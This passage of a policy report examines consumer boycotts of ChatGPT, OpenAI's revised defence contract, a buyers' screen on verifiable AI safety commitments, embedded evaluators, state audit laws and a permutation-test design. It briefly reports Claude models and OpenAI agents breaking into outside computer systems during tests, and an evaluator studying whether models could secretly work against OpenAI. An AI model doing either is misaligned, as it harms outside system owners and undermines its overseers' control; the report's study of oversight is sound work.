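
Company-wide revenue can't show whether particular customers left because of the incidents. Customers who objected may also have had no better supplier to switch to, since agents from both leading suppliers had been involved.

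### The rush to delete ChatGPT

Consumers reacted to the defence dispute in the opposite way to business customers. On the day the government banned Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the US Department of War. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) presents measurements of the response by the app-data company Sensor Tower, and Futurism gives Sensor Tower's later figures.

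| Period in 2026 | Increase in ChatGPT uninstalls | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 295% | The day before |
| 28 February to 3 March | 200% | Daily average of the previous 30 days |
| March | 413% | March 2025 |
| April | 132% | April 2025 |

The first two rows cover the United States. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and Anthropic's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 25% that day.

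The increases look smaller beside the number of people who kept using ChatGPT. The app's daily American users fell by 13% on that Saturday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

The yearly comparisons also need adjusting for user growth, because an app with more users will have more uninstalls even without a protest. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 168% in January and 78% in April. If those are also yearly comparisons, uninstalls per user were about 30% higher in April than a year earlier (2.32 times the uninstalls ÷ 1.78 times the users). In March, when user growth was probably between those two rates, uninstalls per user were two to three times the previous year's level. Most of the protest was therefore over within about two months.

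ChatGPT was back at the top of the American app store by mid-March, according to 9to5Mac. Its share of daily American users of AI chatbots had already been falling before the deal, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini grew. The boycott therefore can't explain all of OpenAI's later trouble in attracting users.

Consumers can easily switch chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, found that only 17.6% relied on a single service. But someone who already uses three chatbots loses little by dropping one and can return to it a month later.

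Consumers could put financial pressure on OpenAI, which had just announced more than 50 million subscribers. If each paid $20 a month, losing 2% of them would cost the company $240 million a year, more than the $200 million maximum value of its 2025 defence contract. However, Sensor Tower counted deleted apps, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

The protest was about surveillance and autonomous weapons and didn't amount to a general preference for stronger safety commitments. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Four days later, its app reached the top of the store as consumers rewarded the company for keeping a different promise.

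### Whether the protest changed OpenAI's contract

OpenAI changed the terms of its contract with the Department of War. The original contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information as consistent with existing law. On 2 March the company announced new wording that bans deliberate tracking or surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

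The ban on using purchased data was a real addition. Data brokers sell location data collected by phone apps, so an agency may be able to buy information it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees before its own talks collapsed (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

The change came two days after the surge in uninstalls, but consumers were not the only critics. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher said publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Legal experts had criticised the deal's wording. In an internal memo, Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's published explanation doesn't mention cancellations.

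The content of the new terms suggests that experts and employees influenced them more than consumers did. The critics had identified specific gaps, while someone who deletes an app doesn't tell the company which clause to rewrite. The cancellations may have made OpenAI act faster, and Altman's concern about how the deal looked fits that. But OpenAI might have made the same changes to keep its researchers, who are harder to replace than a small percentage of subscribers.

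The revision also covered only the part of the contract that had drawn the most criticism and that the department was willing to change. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement to the surveillance terms but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, and legal experts questioned how anyone would enforce it. A consumer deciding whether to return to ChatGPT could read the new clauses but could not check how the department was using the model.

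## Building and testing a screen on AI safety commitments

Customers who can't check how a developer behaves have to rely on someone who can. A useful screen therefore starts with promises that outsiders can verify, and the screener states in advance what it will do if the developer breaks one.

### Writing the rule

If a group of large companies wants to buy AI only from developers that keep certain safety promises, those promises should be hard to fake and specific enough that two honest checkers would reach the same verdict. Many published commitments are either too easy to fake or too vague.

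| Promise | Would two checkers agree? | Cheapest way to fake it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Write a document | Yes |
| Pause if the risk becomes unacceptable | Probably not | Never find the risk unacceptable | Rarely |
| Let no more than 50 named staff reach the model weights | Yes | Misreport the list | Yes, with access to security logs |
| Have an outside laboratory test each major model before release and publish its findings | Yes | Pick a friendly laboratory, or call few models "major" | Yes |

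The first two make poor criteria. The others are better but have loopholes, so the group should approve the laboratory itself and define "major". The definition might cover any model that goes on general sale or that the developer's staff use widely, since a model can do harm before release.

The rule should also name a document and a date. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, so a contract that required it to follow "its safety policy" would have covered five different sets of promises. The group should keep its own copy of the text it screened.

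Some developers that fail the screen today must be able to pass it by improving, or it will only sort developers without changing their behavior. The group could ask for outside testing of each developer's most capable model in the first year and of every major model from the second year. Announcing both stages at the start gives developers that already pass the first stage a reason to keep improving.

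A named checker has to decide whether the developer has kept its word, including whether a danger threshold has been reached. People who have seen much the same evidence can disagree about whether it has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a screen depends on what a developer does after crossing a threshold, but lets the developer decide whether it has crossed, the developer can pass by deciding that it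 hasn't.

The next step is to set the consequence of failing. Members of the group might stop placing new orders 90 days after a failure and not renew existing contracts. They would start buying again once the checker confirmed that the developer had fixed the problem, so that a developer that had already lost their business would still have a reason to improve.

The group also needs a rule for promises that change. If a developer weakens a promise that the group relied on, its pass should end on the day the change takes effect, and the group should then decide whether to readmit it. Under an ordinary screen, somebody has to propose excluding a supplier that everyone already uses, and most organisations will put that off. Automatic expiry instead requires somebody to argue for readmitting the supplier. The checker should compare each promise separately, because a developer may strengthen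 one and weaken another in the same revision.

### Two invented developers

In its 60-page safety policy, Alder promises to pause training whenever the risk becomes unacceptable and to protect its models against the most capable spies, but it allows no outside checks. In its six-page policy, Birch promises to give an approved laboratory two weeks with each major model before release, to let the laboratory publish its findings, and to announce any change to these promises 30 days ahead. The laboratory confirms that Birch did so for its last four models.

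A rater who scored the two policies on their wording would prefer Alder. Under the group's rule, Birch passes, but Alder fails and has 90 days to correct the failure.

Whether Alder changes depends on the same quantities as before. Say the group's members bring it $60 million of profit a year. Their contracts oblige them to stop buying, so Alder estimates a 0.9 chance that they would leave, and it thinks it could replace half of the lost profit. Its expected loss is 60 × 0.9 × 0.5 = $27 million a year. Outside testing would cost $10 million and the two-week wait before each release another $8 million, so Alder would save an expected $9 million by agreeing to both.

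Alder could also cheat by paying $1 million for a superficial report from a friendly laboratory. If the group detects this with probability d, cheating costs Alder 1 + 27d million dollars on average, which is less than $18 million when d is below about 63%. A group that approves laboratories in advance should detect the cheating nearly every time.

Passing doesn't make Birch safe, though. If the laboratory found that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, Birch could still release it without breaking any promise. The screen also needs a condition on what a developer does after a bad result. Sharma proposes that when a company overrides a pause, it should record who decided and why before the release, so that the chief executive can't act first and explain later. The group could require the same record for every serious finding that a developer leaves unfixed,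 and have the laboratory publish it with its report.

Alder might also delete its pledge to pause, since the pledge earns no credit under this screen. That would be a loss if the pledge made its managers even slightly more reluctant to take risks. The group can make deletion less likely by listing a developer's unverified promises without giving credit for them, and by reviewing the developer's pass if it withdraws a promise.

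### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. By late November, they had delivered very different things.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The researchers are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

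Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners and can decide not to renew an arrangement that has become uncomfortable.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they assess. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of a Risk Report, still needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued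 in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A screen that required only "an independent evaluator" would treat METR and Accenture alike.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows how much evidence redaction can remove. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

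Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason, but without the details a screener has to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish added that this project began before the embedding promise and is separate from it, so it isn't a result of the new scheme.

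Screeners can easily mistake an evaluator's name in a model's documentation for evidence that someone checked whether the developer followed its own policies. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 names METR, which had ten working days of access to test the model before its release in September 2026. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the published summary (METR, 2026).

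OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
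| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators are respected and their questions are serious, but they don't have employee-level access. They cannot read the company's Slack messages and may speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a screener needs to know. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the company was retreating from Altman's promise. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support them on access.

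Even an evaluator with full access is limited to the tests that exist. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A screen can establish that a developer ran a test and acted on the results, but not that the model will behave well afterwards.

### Audits under state law

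California has set rules for AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether an AI company has the internal controls required by state law. They may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must report whether the company followed its own safety standards and what the audit could not cover.

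The second law lets the state give a higher credential to auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, who are called independent verification organisations. The legislature gave officials until January 2028 to set this up, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but Newsom brought the deadline for the criteria forward to May 2027. A developer that has had such an audit can point to it in court if somebody sues over harm from a model, which gives it some reason to volunteer for one. Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit, what problems the auditor found and how the company fixed them. The register should open in 2027. Until then, a screener will have to choose its own auditors by name.

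Illinois went further and will require yearly audits from 2028. Developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a certain size must pay independent auditors to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois's attorney general and emergency agency will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance starts in January 2027.

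The fines are small. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* puts the maximum at $3 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 20 minutes at its October 2026 run rate. Customers could add a much larger penalty by refusing to buy from a developer that failed its audit. But the auditor will compare the developer with a framework that the developer wrote, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. A screener still has to set a minimum for what the framework contains. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because no national standards exist yet. Such judgements could also make two auditors' verdicts hard to compare.

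Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, would use securities law instead. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, she models her proposal on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must have an auditor verify that assessment. Zhang proposes similar rules for critical AI safety controls, with regulators examining any serious weakness.

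Her best example is four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other and had not sealed off the test environments properly. An auditor of controls could have asked who was responsible for checking that the environments were sealed, and found that nobody had checked. Such an auditor would be less useful where the controls work as designed but the design is wrong. Securities rules would also not cover OpenAI while it stays private.

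| Check | What the checker can see | What remains hidden or unanswered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal systems, unreleased models, staff | Customer data and model architecture; readers also miss redacted evidence | Since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's four pilots | Selected models, training records and safety tests | Whether OpenAI keeps its commitments | From November 2026 |
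| California's registered auditors | Internal controls and adherence to the company's own standards | Everything at a developer that declines an audit | Register due in 2027 |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the framework asks enough | From 2028 |
| Audits modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley | Whether safety controls operate | Whether a well-controlled model is safe | Proposal only |

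### Legal limits and lost business

Pension trustees must invest in the interests of their members, so they can't sacrifice returns for a cause. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting an asset manager's environmental and social aims influence their retirement plan, although he later awarded no damages. Trustees who adopt an AI safety screen therefore need a financial reason, and they should record it. One reasonable argument is that a developer whose model causes a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits, and a fund that owns the whole market would also own many of the other companies harmed. The argument is weaker when the screen asks for a long delay that would cost the developer billions and mostly benefit people outside the fund.

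Competition law restricts how buyers or investors can act as a group. Rival companies that agree not to buy from a certain supplier risk a charge of illegal boycott. Investors face a similar risk. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, and a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The usual precaution is for an independent body to publish the standard and the test results, and for each buyer to decide alone whether to act on them.

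That precaution weakens the screen. In the invented example, Alder put the chance of losing the group's business at 90% because the members had bound themselves to leave. If each member decides separately and Alder puts the chance at 60%, its expected loss falls from $27 million to $18 million, exactly what passing would cost. Members can restore some of the pressure by writing the condition into their own contracts, which requires agreement only from the developer.

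Some American states have passed laws against screening on environmental and social grounds. A 2021 Texas law required state funds to sell their holdings in financial firms that boycott energy companies, and a 2023 Florida law required public funds to consider only factors that they expect to affect financial risk or return. Neither law was written with AI developers in mind. A Florida fund could still screen developers if it showed that their safety commitments affect returns, and an asset manager with clients in several states could offer the screen as a separate fund that clients can choose. The political risk is harder to plan for, because a legislature that dislikes a new screen can extend its restrictions to cover AI.

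Public buyers also face legal limits on the conditions they can set. Under European Union rules, the criteria in a tender must be linked to the subject of the contract, and American agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs require. A city that buys a chatbot for its libraries could ask for outside tests of that chatbot and for notice if the developer weakens its safeguards, but it would struggle to justify a condition about when the developer will pause the training of future models. Public purchasing is thus better suited to checking products than to influencing what a developer does in its laboratory, where some of the gravest risks may arise. Private customers are free to ask about both the product and the laboratory work.

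The last objection is economic. If Birch waits two weeks before every release and a rival called Cedar doesn't, some customers may move to Cedar, and the market as a whole may become less safe. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The objection is strong against a year-long pause but weak against two weeks of testing, provided the group applies its rule to every supplier, so that Cedar loses the group's business for not waiting. The screen does the most harm when its members hold only the careful developers to their promises, because only those developers made any.

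### Testing the screen on eight developers

Testing whether the group's screen changes developers' conduct requires a comparison with similar developers it doesn't cover, but perhaps only eight developers matter.

Before the screen starts, the researchers should publish the outcome they will measure, the date they will measure it, and the statistical test they will use. Otherwise they could look at a dozen outcomes and report the one that happened to improve. A good choice of outcome is the percentage of major models that an approved laboratory tested before release, with the laboratories supplying the figures.

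The group could then apply the condition to four developers now and to the other four a year later. Ideally, it would choose the first four at random, as in the experiment with Bangladeshi garment factories. If that is impractical, the group can add the condition to each contract when it comes up for renewal. Companies usually set renewal dates years in advance, for reasons unrelated to safety, so the order is close to random. For the first year, the developers still waiting serve as the comparison group.

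With so few firms, the researchers can use a permutation test. If the screen has no effect, each developer would have had the same result whether or not it was in the screened group, and only chance decided which developers were in that group. So the researchers list every possible way of choosing the screened group and count how many would have produced a difference between screened and unscreened developers at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count divided by the number of possible groups, so it can never be smaller than one divided by the number of possible groups.

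| Developers screened, out of eight | Possible groups | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 28 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| 3 | 56 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 = 0.014 |

If the group screens only Alder, even a large improvement cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because Alder would have a one-in-eight chance of showing the best result if the screen had no effect.

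The test can work with four screened developers out of eight. In a hypothetical example, the percentage of models tested externally changes over a year by 30, 25, 20 and 10 points at the screened developers, and by 15, 5, 0 and −5 points at the others. The averages are 21.25 and 3.75, a difference of 17.5 points. Only two of the 70 possible groups of four have a total change of at least 85 points, the screened group's total. These are the screened group itself and the group that replaces its developer at 10 with the developer at 15. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029.

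This calculation tests only whether the screen helped. To allow for the possibility that it did harm, the researchers also have to count equally large differences in the other direction. There are two of these, which raises the p-value to 4/70, or 0.057, just above the 5% level. The choice between the two tests therefore determines whether the result is significant at that level, so the researchers must make it before they see any results.

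Adding developers to the screen in more stages increases the number of possible orders. If two of the eight developers join every six months, there are 8!/(2! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 2,520 possible orders, and the smallest possible p-value falls below 0.001. But with only eight developers, ordinary differences between them could easily hide a modest effect, so a result that isn't significant would be weak evidence that the screen had failed.

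New laws can change developers' behavior in ways that look like the effect of a screen. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A law that affects all eight developers equally doesn't distort the comparison, because it raises both groups' averages equally. But Illinois's audits will apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the two groups need a similar mix of large and small firms when the audits begin in 2028.

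Incidents are harder to balance because they affect particular companies. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. If OpenAI had been one of four screened developers, its reaction would have looked like an effect of the screen. The researchers can repeat the calculation, leaving out one developer at a time, to see whether the result depends on any one of them. They can also pretend that the screen began a year earlier. If a gap between the groups already appears at that point, something other than the screen is causing it.

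The developers still waiting create a bias in the opposite direction. They know the condition is coming and may improve early, which narrows the gap and makes the screen look weaker than it is. Comparing all eight developers with their own records from before the announcement gives some idea of the size of this bias, though the whole industry may have been improving for other reasons.

Eight firms are too few to support much statistical inference, so it would help to know how each firm reached its decision. A developer's internal records might show that it budgeted for outside tests a week after a customer's letter arrived, or that it had signed the laboratory's contract months before. Evaluators with the same access as an employee could look for such records if their agreements allowed them to examine how the company keeps its commitments.
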